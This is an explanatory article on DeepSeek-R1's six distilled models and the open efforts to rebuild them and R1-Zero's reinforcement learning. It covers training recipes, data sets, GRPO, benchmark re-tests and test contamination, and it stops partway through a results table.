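# DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and the open replications of R1

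## What are the R1 distilled models, and how did DeepSeek make them?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers a question it writes out a long chain of thought, in which it tries an approach, checks the result and often starts again. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six much smaller models, called the R1 distilled models, that had learned to write the same kind of reasoning by imitating examples of it. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of all of them. DeepSeek did not publish its training code and published only samples of its training data, so outside groups soon set out to rebuild both the small models and the training behind R1.

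### Learning from examples and learning from scores

A language model begins as a base model, which its developer trains only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. A base model can continue a document, but it has not been trained to answer questions or refuse requests. Developers add that training afterwards, mostly by two methods.

In supervised fine-tuning the developer gathers questions $x$ with complete example answers $y$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make those answers more probable. Training lowers the quantity

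$$-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token $y_t$ of the example, given the question and the part of the answer that comes before. This is imitation, token by token, and it needs a full written answer for every question.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. The model writes its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this because a computer can score the attempts, by comparing a final answer with the known answer or by running code against tests. Such a score is usually called a verifiable reward. On R1's maths and code problems, the reward was 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Nobody has to write out the working for each problem, but a model that never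 gets a problem right learns nothing from it.

### R1-Zero, R1 and the six students

DeepSeek used both methods, starting from V3-Base, its own base model of 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on the project, describes applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, without first training it on example answers, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. This produced R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems that became the standard benchmark for this kind of work, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's written reasoning was hard to read, though, and switched between English and Chinese.

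DeepSeek designed R1 to write more readable answers than its predecessor, R1-Zero. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and trained the result with reinforcement learning. It then used that model to generate solutions to many problems, kept the correct ones, and added general material such as writing and translation. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base again from the start on this combined set of about 800,000 examples. A final round of reinforcement learning, aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning, produced R1.

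DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning six existing models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on that same collection of 800,000 examples.

| Distilled model | Starting model | Initial learning rate | Licence of the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | Apache 2.0 |
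| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Llama 3.1 |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | Apache 2.0 |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Llama 3.3 |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Only the 70B model started from an instruction-tuned model, which Meta had already trained to follow requests and refuse some of them. The other five started from base models. For the two smallest Qwen models, these were Qwen2.5-Math models, which Alibaba had trained with extra mathematics.

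"Distillation", a term older than R1, means training a weaker model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. In classic distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible output. DeepSeek instead trained its students only on the teacher's finished text. This method is easy to copy because anyone who can collect a teacher's answers can train on them.

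### The training data and the recipe

To make the reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and discarded the wrong ones. It used simple rules to check answers that had a fixed form. For other problems, it gave V3, its ordinary chat model, the reference answer and the sampled solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. It also discarded solutions whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 examples.

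DeepSeek also added about 200,000 general training examples, covering writing, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself and some software engineering. Some of these came from the data it had already used to fine-tune V3. For certain tasks, DeepSeek prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before the answer, but it included none for greetings such as "hello".

DeepSeek's breakdown in *DeepSeek-R1* totals 804,745 examples, with an average length of 5,355 tokens. The last column here is the product of the first two.

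| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science (multiple fields) | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The first four rows add up to about 627,000, more than the stated 600,000 reasoning examples, probably because the table counts the software engineering material as code. Mathematics and code make up 92% of the tokens. General material makes up more than a fifth of the examples but only 6% of the tokens.

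DeepSeek trained each student on the collection for two or three epochs (full passes), in batches of 64 examples, with a maximum length of 32,768 tokens and a learning rate that fell gradually to a tenth of its initial value. The collection's 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion. One epoch took roughly 12,600 steps, so a full run took about 25,000 to 38,000 steps and covered 9 to 13 billion tokens. DeepSeek had trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many.

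DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the distilled models. Its researchers write that adding it "could substantially boost model performance" but that they left this to others because they wanted to show what distillation could do alone.

DeepSeek's appendices differ on which model was the teacher. The appendix on data says the reasoning solutions came from the checkpoint at the end of the first round of reinforcement learning, an intermediate model on the way to R1. The appendix on distillation says the same 800,000 examples were generated with "DeepSeek-R1". The first account is more specific and fits the order of the pipeline, because the examples had to exist before R1 did. If the first account is right, the distilled models learned from a slightly weaker model than the one they are named after. The checkpoint that seems to match this stage scored 74.0 on AIME 2024, against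 79.8 for the finished R1. The teacher would also not yet have had the final round of training, which included rewards for harmlessness, and outside groups that generate their data with the public R1 would be using a different teacher from DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek reports that creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $10,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure assumes the teacher model is already available. On the same basis, the whole R1 project took 147,000 hours and cost $294,000, of which R1-Zero accounted for $202,000. These totals exclude salaries, preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips, and the training of V3-Base, which DeepSeek's V3 technical report put at $5.6 million. DeepSeek's list of costs also has no entry for fine-tuning the six student models.

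### How good were they?

The scores below come from DeepSeek's model card. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces measure competitive programming. Codeforces results are ratings like those of chess players. "Pass@1" is the average share of attempts that are correct; for AIME, DeepSeek sampled 64 attempts per problem. The majority column shows the score when only the most common of the 64 answers counts.

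| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct. 2024) | 16.0 | 26.7 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 717 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 63.6 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1820 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
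| Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama-70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| R1 | 79.8 | – | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

The 1.5B model drew attention because it scored 28.9 on AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3, and is small enough to run in a web browser. DeepSeek's researchers called it "remarkable" that so small a model could outperform the best closed models. That holds for mathematics and for closed models that do not reason at length. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four choices would score about 25, the 1.5B model scores 33.8 and GPT-4o scores 49.9. On LiveCodeBench, it gets about half of GPT-4o's score. Long reasoning helps when the answer can be derived from the question.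 It presumably helps much less when the model never learned the chemistry a question requires, and science made up barely 1% of the training text.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model of the time, is a fairer comparison. The distilled 32B and 70B models beat it on every benchmark except Codeforces, where o1-mini's rating of 1820 is well above both of theirs. The 14B model beats o1-mini on the two mathematics tests, scores slightly lower on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, and trails it by more than 300 points on Codeforces.

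Small differences in the AIME column mean little because the test has only 30 problems. Each is worth 3.3 points, so the 32B model's lead over the 70B model amounts to less than one problem. Averaging over 64 attempts evens out chance variation between attempts, but the scores still depend on which problems the organisers set. DeepSeek's own figures also differ between documents. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scores 44.0 on AIME in the model card and 50.0 in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek also warns in the card that the models sometimes skip the chain of thought, which lowers their scores, and advises users to force each response to begin with it.

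The models may also have seen the test questions during training. DeepSeek took its mathematics examples from competitions held before 2023 and filtered out text that overlapped with test questions, but it could not do the same for the text on which Alibaba and Meta had trained the starting models. Other groups later re-ran many of these tests.

DeepSeek fine-tuned both V3-Base and Qwen-32B on the same collection, so their scores give a rough idea of the effect of size, although the researchers do not make this comparison in the paper. After this fine-tuning and before its last round of reinforcement learning, V3-Base scored 78.1 on AIME, 71.2 on GPQA Diamond and 64.6 on LiveCodeBench. Qwen-32B, which has about a twentieth of the parameters, scored 72.6, 62.1 and 57.2. The starting models differ in more than size, but the smaller one came close to the larger one in mathematics and fell further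 behind in science.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning had turned V3-Base into R1-Zero, so it might also work on a small model without a teacher. DeepSeek tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model it used for the 32B student. It ran reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, for a total of more than five million attempts.

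| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by about 26 points on AIME. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that small models that rely on reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still fall short of distilled ones. They also said that surpassing the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. That seems right, because distillation needs a stronger model to imitate.

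For anyone with access to a strong teacher model, the case for distillation is hard to dispute. The comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning for small models, because it rests on one starting model and one training recipe and leaves out the expense of producing the teacher, which was most of the total. DeepSeek's evidence on still smaller models is mixed. In early trials, reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the researchers advise others to use large models for this kind of work. But they also report that about 10,000 updates brought Qwen2-Math-7B, an older Alibaba model, to 22.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The distilled 7B model, which was built on a newer base model, reached 55.5.

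### Licences, a dispute over data, and what DeepSeek held back

The small models spread quickly because people could run them on their own computers. R1 is a download of more than 650 gigabytes. On the day of release, the programmer Simon Willison ran a compressed copy of the 8B student, about 8.5 gigabytes, on his own computer (Willison, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*). He also noticed that Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, listed the students as different sizes of "deepseek-r1". Many people who believed they were running R1 at home were probably running a Qwen or Llama model trained to imitate it.

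DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive software licences. It allows commercial use and modification, and DeepSeek states explicitly that it also allows people to train other models on the outputs. In its release notice, DeepSeek extended that permission to answers from its paid online service. The starting models have their own licences. The Qwen ones use Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive. Meta's Llama licences add conditions, and Willison doubted that DeepSeek could apply the MIT licence to models built on Llama.

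Whether DeepSeek itself trained on American models' outputs is disputed. *DeepSeek-R1* states that V3-Base was trained only on web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately include such text in the final phase of that training. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* that DeepSeek had been harvesting American models' outputs since at least late 2024 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek's statement does not fully answer this allegation because it covers only the base model, not the later fine-tuning. But many of the models the agencies list, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after January 2025, too late to have been used in training the original R1 or its distilled models.

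DeepSeek published the weights, code for running the models and a description of the method, but not the training code or the full set of 800,000 examples. The release appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* offers the data to the public but has "xxx" in place of the address. The version that Nature published in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), offers "data samples" and statistics. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team added technical details, including the kinds of data it had used, in response to Nature's referees. The groups that started work in January 2025 had less information and had to generate their own training examples.

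## Could others rebuild the distilled models from public data?

By mid-2025, outside groups had roughly matched DeepSeek's 7B and 32B distilled models on tests of mathematics, code and science, using training data that anyone can download. The best-known attempt was Open-R1, started about a week after R1's release by Hugging Face, a company that hosts public AI models and data sets. The project's repository, *Open R1*, lists three steps. Step 1 was to rebuild the distilled models using reasoning collected from R1. Step 2 was to reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero. Step 3 was to train a base model in several stages into a finished reasoning model, as DeepSeek had done with R1.

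| Date | Open-R1 release |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First code for training, generating data and testing models |
| 10 February 2025 | OpenR1-Math-220k: R1's solutions to 220,000 mathematics problems |
| 11 March 2025 | CodeForces-CoTs: about 100,000 R1 solutions to 10,000 programming problems |
| 26 May 2025 | Mixture-of-Thoughts: 350,000 R1 solutions in mathematics, code and science, with a 7B model trained on them |

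Hugging Face declared step 1 complete with the May 2025 release, but it has not done so for the other two steps. In March it had written that the main pieces for steps 1 and 2 were in place, and it planned to run reinforcement learning on a 32B coding model. But in May 2026 the repository listed no news after the May 2025 release, and Hugging Face still described the project as a work in progress.

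### Re-testing DeepSeek's scores

Hugging Face's Open-R1 team first checked that DeepSeek's distilled models performed as DeepSeek had reported. The table gives the team's scores for all six models, with DeepSeek's in brackets.

| Distilled model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 30.7 (28.9) | 83.1 (83.9) | 35.8 (33.8) | 16.1 (16.9) |
| Qwen-7B | 50.8 (55.5) | 94.5 (92.8) | 50.5 (49.1) | 37.4 (37.6) |
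| Llama-8B | 43.9 (50.4) | 88.6 (89.1) | 46.7 (49.0) | 37.4 (39.6) |
| Qwen-14B | 65.9 (69.7) | 94.1 (93.9) | 61.5 (59.1) | 51.3 (53.1) |
| Qwen-32B | 69.7 (72.6) | 95.6 (94.3) | 63.1 (62.1) | 56.0 (57.2) |
| Llama-70B | 63.0 (70.0) | 95.1 (94.5) | 67.4 (65.2) | 55.9 (57.5) |

The two sets of scores differ by at most 2.4 points on three of the tests. On AIME, five of the six models scored lower than DeepSeek reported, with the 70B model falling short by 7 points. The repository lists DeepSeek's AIME score for Llama-8B as 41.7, but DeepSeek's paper gives 50.4, so that model's shortfall looks like a success in the repository.

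Hugging Face suggests that the number of attempts per problem explains the differences on a test of only 30 problems. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ and makes $k$ attempts at each problem, the standard error of its score is

$$\frac{1}{30}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{30}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{k}}$$

In the worst case, where the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, this comes to 9.1 points for one attempt per problem, 4.6 points for four and 1.1 points for 64. Hugging Face made 64 attempts per problem. If DeepSeek did the same, chance should rarely produce a gap of even 3 points between the two, let alone 7, and it should not favour DeepSeek five times out of six. A difference in set-up seems more likely, such as in the prompt or in how the software extracted the final answer.

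Published AIME 2024 scores for the 7B model show how much the set-up and the number of attempts can matter. DeepSeek reported 55.5. Hugging Face got 43.3 in February 2025 and later 50.8 and 51.3, while OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker-7B* model card lists 60 for it. The 43.3 is exactly 13 problems out of 30, so it could have come from a single attempt at each problem. A difference of a few points between two models on this test therefore means little unless the same group tested both in the same way.

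### From a problem to a checked solution

The February progress report, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), describes how the team made OpenR1-Math-220k. The team started with 400,000 problems from NuminaMath 1.5, a public collection of math problems with reference answers. They ran R1 on their own cluster of 512 Nvidia H100 chips and prompted it to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so that a program could find the answer. R1 generated two, sometimes four, solutions to each problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long. This produced 800,000 traces, each consisting of a chain of thought and its answer.

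A program called Math-Verify then compared each boxed answer with the reference answer, allowing for different ways of writing the same expression. It found at least one correct solution for 55% of the problems. Some of the rejected solutions were probably correct, because some reference answers were missing or badly formatted. So the team used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to compare the answers for some of the rejected solutions, and this recovered another 28,000 problems. The final set has about 220,000 problems.

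The team got 15 solutions an hour from each chip at first, and 25 after changing software. At those rates, 800,000 solutions would take 32,000 to 53,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 chip-hours, on slightly different chips, to create its whole collection of about the same size, so it presumably ran its own model much more efficiently.

Hugging Face's first distilled model did not quite match DeepSeek's. Hugging Face trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the higher-quality part of the data, 94,000 problems, and the resulting model scored 36.7 on AIME 2024 and 90.6 on MATH-500. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 43.3 and 91.6 in the same evaluation. Adding the other 131,000 problems made Hugging Face's model worse, probably because many of them were easy school exercises.

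Checking code was harder. The March report, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), covers problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website that makes only its shorter test cases public. When the team submitted seven R1 solutions that had passed every public test, the site rejected all seven. Any data set that relies on those public tests will therefore include some wrong programs marked as correct.

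The solutions were still useful for training. The team fine-tuned a 32B coding model on them, and it beat R1, its teacher, on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with a limit of 50 submissions per problem. No model the team tested would have won a medal. The 7B version reasoned at length about programming but answered questions such as "What is the capital of Switzerland" as it had before fine-tuning, unless the team started its response with the marker that opens a chain of thought.

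### A 7B model from open data

Step 1 ended with Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model DeepSeek started from for its 7B. The team first changed a setting in the model's position encoding so that it could handle texts of 32,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned it on the 350,000 verified traces of Mixture-of-Thoughts for five epochs, using eight chips, batches of 128 and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. Counting repeats, the model was trained on about 1.75 million examples. DeepSeek's distilled models were trained on between 1.6 and 2.4 million, drawn from a collection more than twice as large.

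*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026) reports how both models scored on twelve tests later run by a separate group. The table shows some of these results beside Hugging Face's.

| Test | Hugging Face: OpenR1 | Hugging Face: DeepSeek | Guha and colleagues: OpenR1 | Guha and colleagues: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 57.7 | 51.3 |
| AIME 2025 | – | – | 39.7 | 38.0 |
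| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8 | 52.4 | 58.9 | 33.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (version 5) | 39.4 | 37.4 | – | – |
| LiveCodeBench (May 2023 to May 2024) | – | – | 37.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (June 2024 to January 2025) | – | – | 30.7 | 34.5 |

The open model is about as good as DeepSeek's at mathematics. It scored 4.5 points lower on MATH-500 in Hugging Face's test, a gap too large to attribute to chance on 500 problems, but Guha and colleagues found no difference on that benchmark. The testers disagree about which model is better at code.

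Guha and colleagues give the open model an average of 47.2 across all twelve tests and DeepSeek's model 42.9. About half of that lead comes from GPQA Diamond, where their score of 33.2 for DeepSeek's model looks wrong, or at least very sensitive to the set-up. DeepSeek reported 49.1 for the same model, and Hugging Face measured 50.5 and 52.4. The two models are therefore better described as about equal.

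### How much data does it take?

Several other groups published data sets distilled from R1 in the first months of 2025. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the data sets' sizes, methods and results. The groups reported the scores below themselves.

| Data set | Examples | How the makers chose them | AIME 2024, 7B student | AIME 2024, 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
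| AM | 1.4 million | Removed near-duplicates, favoured hard problems, checked answers and ran code | – | 72.7 |
| Synthetic-1 | 894,000 | Checked answers by program or with a model as judge | 30.0 | – |
| DeepSeek (unpublished) | 800,000 | Kept correct and readable solutions | 55.5 | 72.6 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | Checked answers and ran code | 31.3 | 68.0 |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then about 3,000 | Kept problems that smaller models often failed | – | 73.0 |
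| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | Discarded wrong answers, with GPT-4o-mini as judge in mathematics | 20.0 | 63.3 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | Chose for quality, difficulty and variety | – | 56.7 |
| LIMO | 817 | Chose clear, well-organised solutions by rules and with a model's help | – | 57.1 |

The students started from different models. DeepSeek's 7B started from a specialised mathematics model, and the other 7B students here from a general instruction-tuned one. At 32B, DeepSeek and AM used the base model, while the rest used its instruction-tuned version. Some of LIMO's solutions also came from human experts and models other than R1, so it is not purely a copy of R1.

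Even so, 32B students need far less data than 7B students. With 817 examples, a 32B student scores 57.1 on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek's collection, about a thousand times larger, adds only 15 points. *LIMO* argues that a model that already knows the mathematics from its original training needs only a few good examples of how to reason with it. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes four generations of 7B models trained on growing data sets. Their AIME 2024 scores rose from 14.3 with 17,000 examples to 29.3 with 114,000, 60.7 with a million and 69.0 with 1.2 million.

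Dataset size alone does not explain those gains. Synthetic-1 has almost eight times as many examples as OpenThoughts-114k, but training a 7B model on it gave no better results. When Guha and colleagues trained a 7B model on AM's 1.4 million examples, it scored only 28.3. Zhang and colleagues found that the traces in AM and Synthetic-1 tend to be shorter than those in Light-R1 and Open-R1, so AM and Synthetic-1 may contain too many easy problems.

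Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what does matter. In each, they changed one step of the recipe, made 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7B model on them. Choosing questions carefully helped most. For code, taking questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3 across their tests, compared with 36.4 for a mixture of sixteen sources. Keeping the questions that a chat model rated as hardest, or gave the longest answers to, raised code and mathematics scores by 4 to 6 points over a random choice.

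Removing wrong answers, which nearly every project had done, brought no significant gain. In mathematics, a student model trained on a random selection of R1's solutions did slightly better than one trained on a selection that GPT had checked. Hugging Face had found much the same in March, when it trained one model on 200,000 unfiltered solutions and another on the 71,200 that passed two separate checks. After 40 training steps, the model trained on the strictly filtered set led by 72% to 61% on MATH-500, but the gap shrank as training went on. A solution with a wrong final answer presumably still contains a lot of sound working, and strict checks also throw away correct solutions. The Bespoke-Stratos team, for example, kept 25% of its mathematics solutions when a simple program checked the answers, and 73% when GPT-4o-mini did.

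QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scores lower than R1 on average, but models trained on its answers did better than those trained on R1's, by 1.9 points with code questions and 2.6 with mathematics. Guha and colleagues therefore dropped R1 as the teacher for their final data set. They also had QwQ-32B answer each question sixteen times, which enlarged the set without new questions.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason why the choice of answers matters. Ideally, training would minimise

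$$-\sum_{y} p_T(y\mid x)\,\log p_S(y\mid x)$$

where the sum runs over every answer $y$ that the teacher could write to question $x$, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give it. Nobody can compute that sum, so ordinary distillation replaces it with a single sampled answer. Several answers to the same question give the student a better picture of what the teacher might do.

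Guha and colleagues report that OpenThinker2-32B, a second-generation model trained on a million public examples, matched DeepSeek's distilled 32B model on standard tests and beat it by 6 points on AIME 2025. About 600,000 of the training examples came from Open-R1's mathematics data.

### Test questions in the training data

These scores are reliable only if the student has not already seen the test questions. Many of the data sets take problems from the same few collections, NuminaMath above all, so a test question in one collection can end up in several data sets. Zhang and colleagues found that only the Light-R1 and LIMO reports explicitly described properly removing questions that appear in popular tests. They may have undercounted slightly, since their own description of s1K-1.1 also mentions such a step. The Light-R1 team found some MATH-500 questions in OpenThoughts, Open-R1, Bespoke-Stratos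 and other data sets.

The usual way to remove test questions from training data is to search for shared wording. Open-R1's repository includes a program that deletes any training problem that shares eight consecutive words with a test question. *Logics-STEM* (2026), a later project with about 10 million examples and a newer Alibaba model as teacher, looks for thirteen consecutive words and also uses a second method to find similar texts. A search for shared wording can miss questions that have been reworded or translated. It also cannot be applied to Alibaba's original training data for the Qwen models, which is not public.

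Newer tests give some protection against leaked questions. The AIME 2025 problems came out in February 2025, after Alibaba had released the Qwen2.5 models. All the distilled 7B models that Guha and colleagues tested, except the one trained on AM, scored 13 to 18 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. Leaked 2024 questions could explain part of that drop, and so could a harder exam in 2025. But OpenR1-Distill-7B and DeepSeek's 7B still score within two points of each other on the 2025 problems, so leaked questions are unlikely to be the reason they look equal.

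### After the first R1

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and distilled the new version, R1-0528, into Qwen3-8B, a newer Alibaba model. As before, it published the distilled model but not the training data. NVIDIA also used the updated R1 as the teacher for its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models.

By then, models trained on public data had caught up with DeepSeek's original 7B model. OpenThinker3-7B, the last of Guha and colleagues' four generations, scored 53.3 on AIME 2025, against 38.0 for DeepSeek's model. Guha and colleagues also claim a lead of 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond, but this depends on the score of 33.2 they give DeepSeek's model, which is doubtful. With Hugging Face's figure of 52.4, the lead would be about one point.

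In January 2026, Yan and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud released DASD-4B-Thinking along with its training data. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 448,000 examples generated by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model from OpenAI. It scores 88.5 on AIME 2024 and 68.4 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 70.0 and 65.2 for DeepSeek's 70B distilled model, released a year earlier.

The team changed the usual training method in three ways. The student learned first from the teacher's most predictable answers and then from more varied ones. The team favoured answers that the teacher was likely to give and the student was not. At the end, the student began some solutions and the teacher finished them, so the student practised continuing from its own imperfect work. Much of the improvement over 2025 probably comes from the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is a generation newer than the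 ones DeepSeek used. A smaller experiment compared only varied and predictable answers, with 50,000 mathematics examples of each. The student trained on varied answers scored 1.4 points higher on AIME 2024 and 4.2 points higher on AIME 2025.

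## Could others reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero?

Outside groups quickly reproduced R1-Zero's reinforcement learning on a small scale. Within four days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley had used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to search for and check solutions to a number game. By March 2025, two other groups had matched DeepSeek's mathematics result for a 32-billion-parameter model, and they published their code and data. Researchers still disagree about how much of the reasoning was new, because the base models could already do some of it.

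### How GRPO turns scores into training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$. For R1-Zero, $G$ was 16. The program rewarded correct final answers or working code, and also rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the required tags. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group by computing an advantage:

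$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answer and lowers it for every token in the wrong answers, within a limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

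An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing time. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a comparison in which PPO with a common default setting did much worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning.

### The "aha moment"

R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, with 512 answers per step. The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often. While solving an equation, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and rechecked its work. DeepSeek's researchers presented this as evidence that the model had developed self-reflection without anyone teaching it.

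The word "wait" hardly appeared early in R1-Zero's training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both scores and answer lengths jumped. Some of the surge in "wait" may therefore come from the higher limit.

### TinyZero

In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the method on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 6 and 25 can reach 49 with 4 × 6 + 25. A program can check any answer by evaluating the expression.

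The group trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The 0.5B model did not learn to reason. Jiayi Pan, the doctoral student who led the project, reported on X that models from 1.5B upward learned to try combinations, check the results and revise them. Pan also reported that three reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Training the 3B model took two graphics chips and less than $30 of computing time.

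The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the Berkeley researchers claimed to have replicated R1. Pan had claimed only to reproduce R1-Zero in Countdown, and had warned that the group had not tested the method on general reasoning, which would take far more computing power. The newspaper included that warning further down. R1-Zero's own reinforcement learning cost nearly 7,000 times the $30 in the headline.

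Countdown is also unusually well suited to teaching a model to check its work. The question includes the target number, so the model can check whether its answer is right before giving it, which is usually not possible with competition mathematics problems.

### Ten base models

TinyZero used only Qwen models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to ten base models from several families, using about 8,000 school and competition problems for each. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows seven of the models, with AIME scores averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

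| Base model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 | 23.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 19.4 | 39.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.6 | 70.6 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.8 | 34.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 78.2 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
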